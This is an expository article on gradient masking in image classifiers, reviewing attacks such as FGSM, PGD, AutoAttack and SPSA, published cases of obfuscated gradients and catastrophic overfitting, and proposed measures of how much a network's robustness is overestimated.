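# Measuring how far a neural network masks its gradients

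## What gradient masking is and which attacks reveal it

Gradient masking occurs when a neural network's gradients are a poor guide to the small input changes that would fool it. Image classifiers are the usual case. Changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for anyone to notice can often make a classifier mistake one object for another, and the standard way to find such a change is to follow a gradient. If the gradient doesn't lead to such a change, the search fails and the network looks robust, even though small changes that would fool it still exist. The term was in use by 2017, and researchers have mostly treated masking as something a network either has or lacks, although networks differ widely in how much of their apparent robustness is false.

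An adversarial example for an input $x$ with true label $y$ is a second input $x'$ that lies close to $x$ and that the network classifies wrongly. For images, closeness is commonly defined by limiting the change to every pixel value, $\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where the budget $\epsilon$ is often 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. To decide how to change the pixels, the attacker uses the input gradient $\nabla_x L(x,y)$, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss $L$ rises as that pixel value rises. (Training uses a different gradient, the one with respect to the network's weights.) Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a specified attack and budget.

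Robust accuracy under any single attack is an upper limit on the true figure, because the adversarial examples an attack finds are real but it may miss others. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a network's obscurity to an attack $f$ as $L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta,f)$, where $L(\theta)$ is the average worst-case loss of a network with weights $\theta$ and $\hat L(\theta,f)$ is the average loss that $f$ causes. Nobody can compute $L(\theta)$ for a network of ordinary size, so in practice the strongest available attack, called the reference attack, stands in for the worst case. The overestimate is then robust accuracy under $f$ minus robust accuracy under the reference attack.

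### The attacks

The oldest attack still in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It takes one step of full size:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

The formula treats the loss as linear around $x$. A change $\delta$ then raises the loss by $\delta^\top\nabla_x L$, and an attacker raises it most by moving each pixel by the whole budget $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. The total gain is $\epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, a sum over all pixels, so many invisible changes can add up to a large increase in the loss. This is the exact worst case for logistic regression, but it may not be for a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) state in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM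 finds the optimal change if the input gradient is constant everywhere inside the budget.

Goodfellow and colleagues believed that networks were nearly linear in this sense, and the attack's success seemed to support this. With a generous budget of 0.25, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of altered handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones. FGSM evidently often works even where its assumption fails, but when it doesn't work, that is only weak evidence that the network has no adversarial examples within the budget.

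Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one large step with many small ones:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ clips every pixel back into the allowed range. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget, and careful evaluators run it several times. PGD tolerates a curved loss because it computes a fresh gradient after each step. However, those gradients must still point toward higher loss, and runs from different starting points must end at about the same loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, checked the second requirement by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended at maxima that were far apart but had tightly clustered loss values. They therefore conjectured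 that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They allowed that isolated, much higher maxima might exist which gradients do not reach, a possibility that matters when a network masks its gradients.

PGD can also fail for a duller reason. Write $z_i$ for the network's logits (its raw class scores) and $p_i$ for the probabilities it derives from them. The input gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

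$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

As $p_y$ approaches 1, every term shrinks towards zero, and finite computer arithmetic rounds the result to exactly zero. Multiplying all logits by a large constant has this effect on confident predictions without changing any decision. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a published classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Almost every entry of its input gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant left the classifier's adversarial examples unchanged but let PGD estimate its robustness far more accurately.

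Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that leaves the user nothing to tune:

- a version of PGD that chooses its own step size and climbs the cross-entropy loss;
- the same method on a ratio of logit differences, from which the scale cancels, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, also gradient-based and also aimed at nine classes;
- Square Attack, which spends 5,000 queries on the network and uses no gradient at all.

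AutoAttack counts an input as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, it produced a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10% in 13 cases. Croce and Hein explicitly presented it as only a minimum test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses it and describes it as a popular benchmark.

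Like Square Attack, SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) does not use the input gradient. Uesato and colleagues turned it into an attack. SPSA draws a random vector $v$ of plus and minus ones, queries the network at $x+\delta v$ and $x-\delta v$ for some small distance $\delta$, and estimates the slope along $v$ from the difference between the two outputs. It averages many estimates, takes a step and clips the result to the budget. The exact gradient describes only an infinitely small neighbourhood, but SPSA's two queries are a finite distance apart, so it can detect a trend that the gradient does not show. SPSA reduced the accuracy of one ImageNet defence, which cleaned its inputs with a denoising network, from 75% to 0%.

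In a transfer attack, the attacker uses the gradients of a second network, often an undefended one, to compute adversarial examples, then tries them on the target. This often works, but success depends on how similar the two networks are. Uesato and colleagues describe a defended model that lost almost no accuracy to a transfer attack, although its true accuracy under attack was 0%.

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define it as an attack constructed after the defence is completely specified, using full knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the agreed limits on the attacker. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their designers had already tested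 with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated. AutoAttack is automatic, so an overestimate of robustness that uses it as the reference attack may be too small.

### Fragile, robust and masked

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) contrasts three networks by how close the decision boundary, the surface at which the predicted class changes, lies to a data point and whether the gradient points towards it. In a fragile network, the boundary is close and the gradient points towards it, so a short step along the gradient crosses it. In a robust network, the boundary is farther away, and an attack within the budget fails because it can't reach it. In a masked network, the boundary is as close as in the fragile one, but the gradient points somewhere else. The masked network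 can therefore get the same high score under FGSM as the robust one.

Gomes also plotted the loss along the gradient direction for networks trained on CIFAR-10. On an undefended network, the loss climbs quickly and stays high. On a robust network, it climbs much less. On a masked network, it rises sharply very near the data point and then drops rapidly, so a full-budget step lands beyond the spike, where the loss is low again. The masked network's gradient is correct at the point where the attacker computes it, but it gives no information about the loss a full-budget step away.

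Sometimes a component that the designer added masks the gradients. Athalye and colleagues reserve the term obfuscated gradients for this case and distinguish three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, typically because some operation has no usable derivative. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros (at ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000). This is a step function, so it gives an attacker no gradient to follow. A network with this encoding kept 50% accuracy under its designers' own attack at a budget of 0.031 (roughly 8/255). Athalye and colleagues left the forward pass unchanged but used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute the gradient, which reduced accuracy to 0%. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training reached without the encoding.

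Stochastic gradients arise when the network is randomized at test time. Stochastic activation pruning switches off a random selection of neurons on each run, so the gradient from a single run applies only to that selection. An attack that averaged the gradient over ten runs reduced accuracy to 0% at the same budget.

Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation. PixelDefend "purifies" an image with a generative model, a network that has learned what typical images look like, before passing it to the classifier. Differentiating through that procedure is like differentiating through an extremely deep network, so the gradient becomes vanishingly small or extremely large. PixelDefend's designers reported 46% accuracy, but an attack using an approximate gradient instead of the exact one reduced this to 9%.

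This 2018 case study examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied on one of these effects, and the attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

### Masking that training produces

A network can also mask its gradients without any such component in its design. The cause is usually a shortcut in adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs that an attack has altered using the network's current weights. Ideally, the attack would always find the worst change within the budget. PGD comes close, but taking $N$ steps per input multiplies the computation needed for training by about $N$, so it is tempting to use FGSM, which takes only one step.

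Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed what this invites. Let $h$ be the network and $x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}$ the input that FGSM produces against it. Single-step adversarial training looks for the $h$ that minimises the average of $L(h(x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}),y)$, and a sufficiently flexible network can make that quantity small in two ways. It can become robust:

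$$L\big(h(x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}),y\big)\;\approx\;\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(h(x'),y\big)\;\approx\;0$$

Or it can make FGSM a bad attack:

$$L\big(h(x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}),y\big)\;\ll\;\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(h(x'),y\big)$$

Training measures only the left-hand side, which is low in both cases, and not the right-hand side, which differs between them. The second solution is possible because the same weights determine both how the network classifies an altered input and which alteration FGSM proposes. Even undefended networks easily classify the altered inputs that FGSM produces from such a network, so the attack has become weaker in general, which goes beyond ordinary overfitting to one attack. Tramèr and colleagues liken this to reward hacking, where a learning system scores well on its formal objective by means its designer did not intend, and their measurements on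 two ImageNet networks are consistent with this explanation. Their fix was to take some of the altered training inputs from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network in training cannot influence.

A hint of gradient masking appeared as early as 2014, when Goodfellow and colleagues reported that FGSM training cut their MNIST network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Examples generated on the original network, before FGSM training, gave the trained network an error of 19.6%. The difference is small, but the attack using the trained network's own gradient should have caused the higher error.

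Training can shift abruptly to the second solution. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) used the term catastrophic overfitting for cases where, during single-step adversarial training, accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to 0% while robustness to the single-step attack stays high. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded one such collapse on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Judged by FGSM alone, the network would have seemed to become about twice as robust.

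Wong and colleagues found that starting the FGSM step from a random point inside the budget prevented the collapse in their runs, and that the resulting network kept about 46% accuracy under PGD. They suggested that the random start helps by exposing the network to more varied alterations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue, with good evidence, that it helps by making the average alteration smaller, because the linear approximation tends to be more accurate over a shorter distance. Plain FGSM without a random start did about as well when the step was cut from 8/255 to 7/255 (45.35% against 45.60%). The random start also doesn't prevent the collapse at every budget. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was again 0%. Even at a workable budget, the collapse can still happen if training runs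 longer. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the random start delayed it by about fifty epochs, from the 20th to the 70th. The result can therefore depend on when training stops. Without a random start, Wong and colleagues' network ended at 0.00% under PGD, but the same recipe stopped early gave 38.86%.

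## Why a yes-or-no verdict makes networks hard to compare

Researchers who suspect gradient masking usually check for a few symptoms. Athalye and colleagues published the best-known list, and Gomes singles out three of its items:

- an attack that only queries the network does better than one that uses its gradients;
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change fools the network on fewer than 100% of inputs;
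- a larger budget does not lower the network's accuracy.

The full list has two more signs of gradient masking: a single-step attack beats an iterative one, and randomly sampling 100,000 or more points within the perturbation budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.

None of this should happen if the gradient attack works properly. An attacker who can compute gradients can also send queries, so access to gradients should never make an attack worse. If the query-based attack does better, the gradients were probably pointing the gradient attack in the wrong direction. An attacker with no limit on the size of the change can set every pixel to mid-grey, as Gomes points out, which leaves nothing to classify. If such an attack still fails on some inputs, it has missed changes that would have worked. Every change allowed at a budget of 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255,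 so an attack that gains nothing from a much larger budget is searching badly.

Gomes objects that these tests are mostly binary. Each checks whether one accuracy is higher than another or whether an attack's success rate reaches 100%. An evaluator could also record the size of the difference, but it would be hard to interpret. A query-based attack gets stronger with more queries, so its lead over PGD depends partly on how long the evaluator runs it. Accuracy under an unlimited attack is also a number, but such an attack can make changes far larger than those anyone claims a network can withstand.

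In an invented example, network A has 50% accuracy under PGD, 48% under a query-based attack and 45% under the reference attack, while network B has 65%, 30% and 5%. Both fail the checklist because the query-based attack lowers their accuracy further than PGD does. However, PGD overestimates A's robustness by 5 points and B's by 60. A is fairly robust, and PGD is a slightly weak attack on it, while B has almost no robustness. Someone who saw only the PGD accuracies and the two failures would prefer B. The verdict also wouldn't help anyone trying to repair B. If a change in training cut the overestimate from 60 points to 10, the query-based attack might still beat PGD, and B would fail again.

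Real defences differ about as much. Uesato and colleagues calculated how much lower the accuracy of five defences was under their attacks than under the original type of evaluation. The drop was 75 percentage points for the denoising defence that SPSA broke, more than 65 for PixelDefend, more than 35 for a randomized defence, 15 for a non-differentiable one and essentially zero for PGD adversarial training. Each drop is a lower bound on how much the original evaluation overestimated robustness, unless accuracy has already reached 0%.

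### Passing the checklist while masking

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of symptoms might not cover every case of masking, but many researchers have treated the absence of symptoms as proof that a defence is sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that did this and offers a counterexample.

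Popovic and colleagues' counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or to the outputs of its layers. Adversarial training sets the strength of the noise. They trained a network on 100 classes of ImageNet, with and without the noise, at a budget of 4/255. Under ten-step PGD, the network without noise kept 50.94% accuracy and the one with noise in its weights kept 60.60%, an apparent gain of almost ten points. When they averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise before taking a step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, so the noise had made the network about six points less robust.

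Popovic and colleagues made sixteen such comparisons, covering two architectures, two budgets and several ways of adding noise. In all sixteen, the noise seemed to improve robustness under ordinary PGD but reduced it under averaged PGD. Ordinary PGD overestimated robustness by 3.4 to 17.8 points.

One weakness of the counterexample is that Popovic and colleagues cite the defence's original paper for the claim that it passes all five tests, and don't report repeating the tests on their own networks. Still, such a defence could pass because the noise blurs the gradient without making it useless, so extra steps and larger budgets still help the attacker. The noise also disturbs the measurements that a query-based attack relies on. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an averaged-gradient attack to the checklist but accept that even this may miss some cases.

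Researchers still use the checklist. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, propose A3, a small module that rescales a network's internal signals. They conclude that A3 does not rely on obfuscated gradients because accuracy falls as PGD takes more steps and as the budget grows, and because Square Attack is weaker than AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks.

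In the paper's own results, A3 raised an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under 100-step PGD from 47.51% to 57.01%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 44.28% to 47.28%. PGD's overestimate relative to AutoAttack therefore tripled, from 3.2 points to 9.7. A3 does seem to make the network more robust, but about two thirds of the gain measured with PGD disappears under AutoAttack. Another gradient attack, which uses the logits instead of the cross-entropy loss, lowered the A3 network's accuracy to 52.33% in only 30 steps. Without A3, the same attack was slightly weaker than 100-step PGD. This suggests that A3 makes the cross-entropy gradient less useful for finding adversarial examples, even though the network passes all three tests.

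Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, had a more explicit reason to suspect masking. They attacked an object detector built from spiking neurons, which communicate through all-or-nothing signals. Ten steps of PGD reduced the detector's accuracy by 92.0%, but a stronger attack with 100 steps reduced it by only 89.4%. Kang and Baek acknowledge that this resembles obfuscated gradients, but they reject that explanation, partly because attacks transferred from other networks had practically no effect and partly because the attack removed more detections as the number of steps rose. That rise is reasonable evidence, since the attack tries to lower the detector's confidence and doesn't target accuracy directly. But it shows only that the gradients carry some information, and a better attack could still find many weaknesses that they don't reveal.

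A yes-or-no check is especially limiting when a paper's main claim is a comparison. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compare neural networks with kernel machines, an older family of models that classify an input by its similarity to training examples. They find kernel machines up to 40 percentage points more robust on tasks with several classes, and they use SPSA to check for inadvertent masking. If their gradient attack overestimated one family's robustness more than the other's, part of the gap would be an artefact, and the size of that part would matter more than whether any masking was present.

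### Comparing two versions of one defence

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) had to compare degrees of masking directly in *Keep It Real*. They studied defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it, in the hope that compression discards the attacker's changes. One of the compression models, CRDR, has an adjustable level of realism, which is how closely its reconstructions resemble natural images as a group. At high realism, it adds plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, to replace what compression removed.

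Under 400-step PGD at a budget of 4/255, an ImageNet classifier behind CRDR kept 7.68% accuracy at low realism and 19.22% at high realism. Räber and colleagues wanted to know whether realism made the classifier more robust or just masked its gradients more. They suspected some masking in both versions, so a yes-or-no test couldn't settle this.

One of their tests replaces the gradient with random noise. They applied it to another compression model, Hyperprior, which looked suspiciously strong because its classifier kept 78.92% accuracy under the same attack, against 79.20% with no attack. When they replaced the gradient through Hyperprior with a random vector, accuracy was 79.22%, so the real gradient helped the attacker no more than noise did. An attack that took its gradients from a separate network trained to imitate Hyperprior later reduced accuracy to 0.98%.

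This test takes little compute and is easy to interpret, but it identifies only the extreme case in which the gradient is useless. Räber and colleagues report it only for Hyperprior. To compare the two versions of CRDR, they plotted the loss around an attacked image and calculated the standard deviation of each surface. The standard deviation was 0.0544 for the classifier without a defence, 0.3343 with low-realism CRDR and 0.3156 with high-realism CRDR. They concluded that the two versions showed "comparable levels of gradient masking" and that realism itself made the classifier more robust.

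However, the standard deviation is a rough measure of masking. A spiky surface has a high standard deviation, but so does a smooth, steep one, which is ideal for an attacker. The value also depends on the scale of the loss.

Their accuracy figures allow a more direct comparison. At 4/255, low-realism CRDR kept 16.24% accuracy under ten-step PGD and high-realism CRDR kept 36.10%. If 400-step PGD is the reference, the ten-step attack overestimated robustness by 8.6 points at low realism and 16.9 points at high realism, about twice as much. As a share of the ten-step accuracy, though, the overestimates are similar, at 53% and 47%. So "comparable" is defensible for the overestimate as a share of accuracy, but not in points. High realism keeps part of its advantage under the longer attack, where its lead shrinks from 19.9 points to 11.5.

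### Two meanings of "degree"

A degree of masking can mean how badly the gradient at the input predicts the worst case nearby. Let $\delta^*_\epsilon(x)$ be the change within the budget $\epsilon$ that raises the loss most. One possible formula is

$$M_\epsilon = 1-\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)),\ \delta^*_\epsilon(x)\big)\Big]$$

where the cosine is 1 if the two directions agree and 0 if they are perpendicular. $M_\epsilon$ is 0 if the sign of the gradient always gives the direction of the worst change, and about 1 if it does no better than a random direction. One could instead compare the loss that the gradient predicts with the highest loss within the budget. In either case, the definition describes the network and its inputs without mentioning an attack. In practice, the evaluator has to replace $\delta^*_\epsilon(x)$ with the best change that some attack can find.

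The formula includes the budget because a gradient may be a good guide only for a short distance. Räber and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the budget affects masking. They argue that changing it has no influence, but when imitation gradients sometimes beat the real ones at a budget of 16/255, they attribute this partly to increased masking.

The other meaning is the overestimate under a named attack $f$. With $\mathrm{acc}_\epsilon$ for robust accuracy and $r$ for the reference attack, it is

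$$O_\epsilon(f)=\mathrm{acc}_\epsilon(f)-\mathrm{acc}_\epsilon(r)$$

The overestimate depends on the attack as well as the network. In the collapse that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded, it was 86.7 points for FGSM and zero for PGD, even though the network and its gradients were the same.

Changing the named attack can even reverse the order of two networks. The table gives overestimates calculated from the accuracies Räber and colleagues report for ten-step attacks at 4/255. For each defence, the reference is the strongest attack in their comparison.

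| Named attack | Hyperprior (points) | High-realism CRDR (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| PGD through the whole defence | 77.9 | 1.4 |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 47.8 | 25.3 |
| PGD that ignores compression when computing gradients | 10.0 | 21.9 |
| PGD with gradients from an imitation network | 0.0 | 13.1 |

Ordinary PGD overestimates Hyperprior's robustness far more than CRDR's. If the attacker runs the compression but leaves it out of the gradient calculation, CRDR's robustness is overestimated more. Presumably this shortcut gives a usable gradient for Hyperprior, which changes images only a little, but not for CRDR, which changes them too much.

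The size of an overestimate also depends on the reference attack. PGD through the whole defence overestimates CRDR's robustness by 1.4 points in this table, but by 16.9 points when the reference is 400-step PGD. An overestimate therefore means little unless the evaluator names both attacks, their settings and the budget.

### What a useful scale needs

A scale needs a zero point that indicates no masking. The overestimate has one by construction, but a reading of zero shows only that the reference attack found nothing extra, which can easily happen when that attack is weak. $M_\epsilon$ also has a natural zero, but it is too strict for ordinary use. Almost any deep network has some curvature in its loss, so even a genuinely robust one would score above zero. In practice, the evaluator has to establish a normal value by measuring a network whose robustness has held up under strong attacks.

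Any substitute that takes less compute must also rank networks in the same order as the quantity it stands for, but it doesn't have to be proportional to that quantity. If network B above got a worse score than network A, the scale would be useful even if the score weren't twelve times as bad. Since the choice of attack can reverse the order of two networks, the evaluator has to specify the target quantity before testing whether a substitute tracks it. Gomes, for example, compares his metrics with the difference between FGSM accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy.

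Comparisons between architectures are harder. Gomes concedes that the same defence may get different values on different architectures, so each architecture first needs a benchmark from a reliably robust model. He doesn't consider this a serious problem, because few architectures are widely used at the state of the art. That is reasonable for comparing two versions of a common image classifier, but it wouldn't help someone compare a neural network with a kernel machine.

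Finally, a substitute has to take less compute than the reference attack, since otherwise the evaluator could just run the attack. The reference attack may itself take too long to run in full. Räber and colleagues used 5,000 images for their longest attacks instead of their usual 50,000. A slow defence makes an iterative attack slower still, because the attack has to run the defence again at every step. Räber and colleagues report that one defence, which cleans images with a diffusion model (a generator that removes noise in many small steps), takes more than 60 minutes to process 100 images, while CRDR takes 1.5 seconds.

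Gomes hopes for a metric that would reveal masking the way validation accuracy reveals overfitting. A network that has memorized its training data does well on those data and worse on validation data, which it hasn't seen. The difference shows how much the network has overfit, and a developer can watch it grow during training without knowing the cause. A masking metric could be just as convenient, and it would show gradual changes that a checklist misses.

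Robustness measured with an attack is less reliable than validation accuracy. Validation examples are a random sample of the inputs that matter, so if the developer hasn't used them to make choices, the network's average accuracy on them is an unbiased estimate, and a larger sample makes it more precise. But nobody can draw a random sample of worst cases. An attack that misses adversarial examples always makes the network look safer than it is, and testing more images doesn't correct this, because the attack may fail in the same way on all of them.

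The nearest equivalent of validation data is an attack that was not used in training. This works well for detecting catastrophic overfitting, which PGD exposes. But if a network was trained against PGD, the evaluator has to test it with a different attack, which may not find the adversarial examples that PGD misses.

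## Measuring the gap between single-step and iterative attacks

An evaluator can measure masking by running FGSM and PGD on the same inputs at the same budget and comparing the losses they reach. If the loss is nearly linear within the budget, one full-size step raises it about as much as many small steps do. If FGSM reaches a low loss and PGD a much higher one, the gradient at the input poorly predicted how the loss changes within the budget.

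Write $\bar L_0$ for the network's mean loss on unaltered ("clean") inputs, $\bar L_F$ for its mean loss under FGSM and $\bar L_P$ for its mean loss under PGD. The gap has three versions:

- the loss gap, $\bar L_P-\bar L_F$;
- the gain ratio, $(\bar L_F-\bar L_0)/(\bar L_P-\bar L_0)$, which is the share of PGD's increase in loss that FGSM also achieves;
- the accuracy gap, $\mathrm{acc}_\epsilon(\mathrm{FGSM})-\mathrm{acc}_\epsilon(\mathrm{PGD})$, which is FGSM's overestimate when PGD is the reference attack.

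Suppose a robust network has a mean loss of 0.5 on clean inputs, 1.6 under FGSM and 1.8 under PGD. Its loss gap is 0.2 and its gain ratio is 1.1/1.3, or 0.85. A masked network has losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 6.0, which give a loss gap of 5.7 and a gain ratio of 0.2/5.9, or 0.03. The masked network would look safer if judged by FGSM alone, because its loss under that attack is only 0.3.

The gain ratio subtracts the clean loss so that it counts only the loss each attack adds. If a network's loss is 0.5 on clean inputs, 0.5 under FGSM and 2.0 under PGD, a plain ratio of losses would be 0.25 even though FGSM added no loss. It's also safer to average the losses over all inputs before dividing. If PGD barely raises the loss on a few inputs, their individual ratios can be very large and dominate an average of ratios.

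The gain ratio can be negative. In *SORA*, a paper about a single-step training method of the same name, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) discuss "abnormal" adversarial examples, which have a lower loss than the clean inputs they came from. These become more common during catastrophic overfitting. A negative ratio is therefore meaningful, and evaluators shouldn't round it up to zero.

### Cost and the scale of the logits

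FGSM needs one gradient per input, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. PGD needs one gradient per step for each restart. Comparing FGSM with ten-step PGD on 1,000 images, using one restart, therefore takes 11,000 gradients, plus a forward pass to score each altered image. All three versions of the gap can be computed from these runs, and the FGSM calculation also gives the clean loss. The accuracy gap can take fewer gradients because PGD can stop on an image as soon as the network misclassifies it, whereas the loss gap and gain ratio require every step.

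FGSM training already provides the single-step half of the comparison. Teymourian and colleagues count two forward and two backward passes per batch for FGSM training and eleven of each for training with ten-step PGD, including the passes that update the weights. Running ten-step PGD as a check on every batch would make FGSM training take about six times as much computation, but checking one batch in a hundred would add about 5%.

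Multiplying all the logits by a constant $c$ changes no decision, so ideally it wouldn't change a measure of masking either. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-cm})$, where the margin $m$ is the correct class's original logit minus the other one. Take an input whose margin is 2 when clean, 0.5 after FGSM and −1 after PGD, so that only PGD fools the network:

| Multiplier $c$ | Loss gap | Gain ratio | Attack that succeeds |
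|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.48 | PGD only |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.29 | PGD only |
| 10 | 9.99 | 0.0007 | PGD only |

With two classes, $c$ doesn't affect the sign of any gradient entry, so both attacks make the same changes as before and the accuracy gap stays the same. With more classes, $c$ also affects how much weight the gradient gives each wrong class, so the accuracy gap may shift somewhat.

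The gain ratio depends on the scale $c$. Cross-entropy is nearly flat for confident correct predictions and nearly linear for confident wrong ones, so a large $c$ reduces FGSM's gain in this example and increases PGD's. Calculating the ratio from the margins instead of the losses removes this dependence, and here it gives $(2-0.5)/(2-(-1))=0.5$ for every $c$.

The loss gap, accuracy gap and gain ratio can't reveal gradient masking if $c$ is so large that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. FGSM then returns the clean image and PGD stays at its starting point, so both gaps are close to zero, as they would be for an ideal network, and the gain ratio is undefined or meaningless. An evaluator should check for zero gradients before interpreting any of these measures.

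### What single-step training does to the gap

Tramèr and colleagues measured the gap on ImageNet networks with a variant of FGSM that takes one full-budget step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. They tested an undefended Inception v3 network and one adversarially trained with the same single-step attack at budgets of up to 16/256. For each network, they compared the loss from the single step with that from an iterative attack on 1,000 random test images. The resulting "approximation ratio" was 19% for the undefended network and 7% for the trained one. For a second architecture, Inception ResNet v2, the ratios were 17% and 8%.

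The 19% and 7% only make sense as the share of the iterative attack's loss that the single step reaches. Tramèr and colleagues write that the single step "gets within 19% of the optimum loss", which would normally mean that it reaches at least 81% of the optimum. The fall to 7% would then mean that training had made the attack better, but they conclude that it made the attack worse. Their MNIST results also support reading the figures as shares, since some of the masked networks there score 0%, which would otherwise describe a perfect attack. The paper doesn't mention subtracting the clean loss, so its figures are probably plain ratios of losses and not quite the gain ratio defined above.

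Two further measurements support the diagnosis of masking. The average cosine between the single-step change and the iterative one was 0.13 for the undefended Inception v3 and 0.02 for the trained one, so after training the two attacks changed the image in almost unrelated directions. The average size of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that training weakened the single-step attack by flattening the loss around each image, since a flatter loss would have made the gradient smaller.

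A low ratio alone is not evidence of masking. Even the undefended network's ratio is only 19%, although a single step already fools it on most images, because an iterative attack can drive its loss much higher.

Tramèr and colleagues also report error rates on 10,000 images at a budget of 16/256. They tested the single-step attack, a two-step version of it, and an attack that uses half the budget on a random step before computing a gradient. The random step is meant to escape the sharply curved region around the image.

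| Network | Approximation ratio | Error, single step | Error, random step first | Error, two steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inception v3, undefended | 19% | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, single-step training | 7% | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 17% | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step training | 8% | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

With the two-step attack as the reference, training widened Inception v3's accuracy gap from 16.7 to 31.7 points but hardly changed Inception ResNet v2's (19.2 points before and 20.2 after), although the latter's approximation ratio halved. This is partly because two steps make a weak reference attack. The accuracy gap also reflects only the images that switch between correct and incorrect classification, no matter how much the loss rises on the others.

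The random step separates the masked and undefended networks more clearly. It raised the error by 10.4 and 5.6 points on the two undefended networks, and by 38.2 and 16.1 points on the trained ones. The comparison takes only two gradients per image. On the trained Inception v3, the random-step attack beat the two-step attack, which uses twice as many gradients, so the attack with the most steps is not always the best reference. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this network's local gradients are worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples.

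This shortcut stops working once a network has been trained against it. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on examples from an attack with a random first step. The network's accuracy was more than 90% under that attack but 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

Their own remedy, which takes some of the training examples from other, fixed networks, partly restored the ratio. Two versions of Inception v3 trained this way scored 13% and 18%, and Inception ResNet v2 scored 14%. Although 18% is almost the undefended network's value, the network that scored it was still not robust. Its error under iterative attacks was similar to that of the ordinary single-step-trained network, while its error under the single-step attack was 43.3% instead of 26.6%. The remedy had removed much of the network's false robustness without adding much real robustness. The ratio can detect the loss of false robustness,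 but it doesn't measure how robust a network is.

The MNIST results support Gomes's point that each architecture needs its own benchmark. FGSM training lowered the ratio in all five networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested. In one convolutional network it fell from 17% to 0%, and in a fully connected one, which is closer to linear, it fell from 49% to 16%. A ratio of about 16% therefore indicates considerable masking in the fully connected network but is normal for the convolutional one when undefended.

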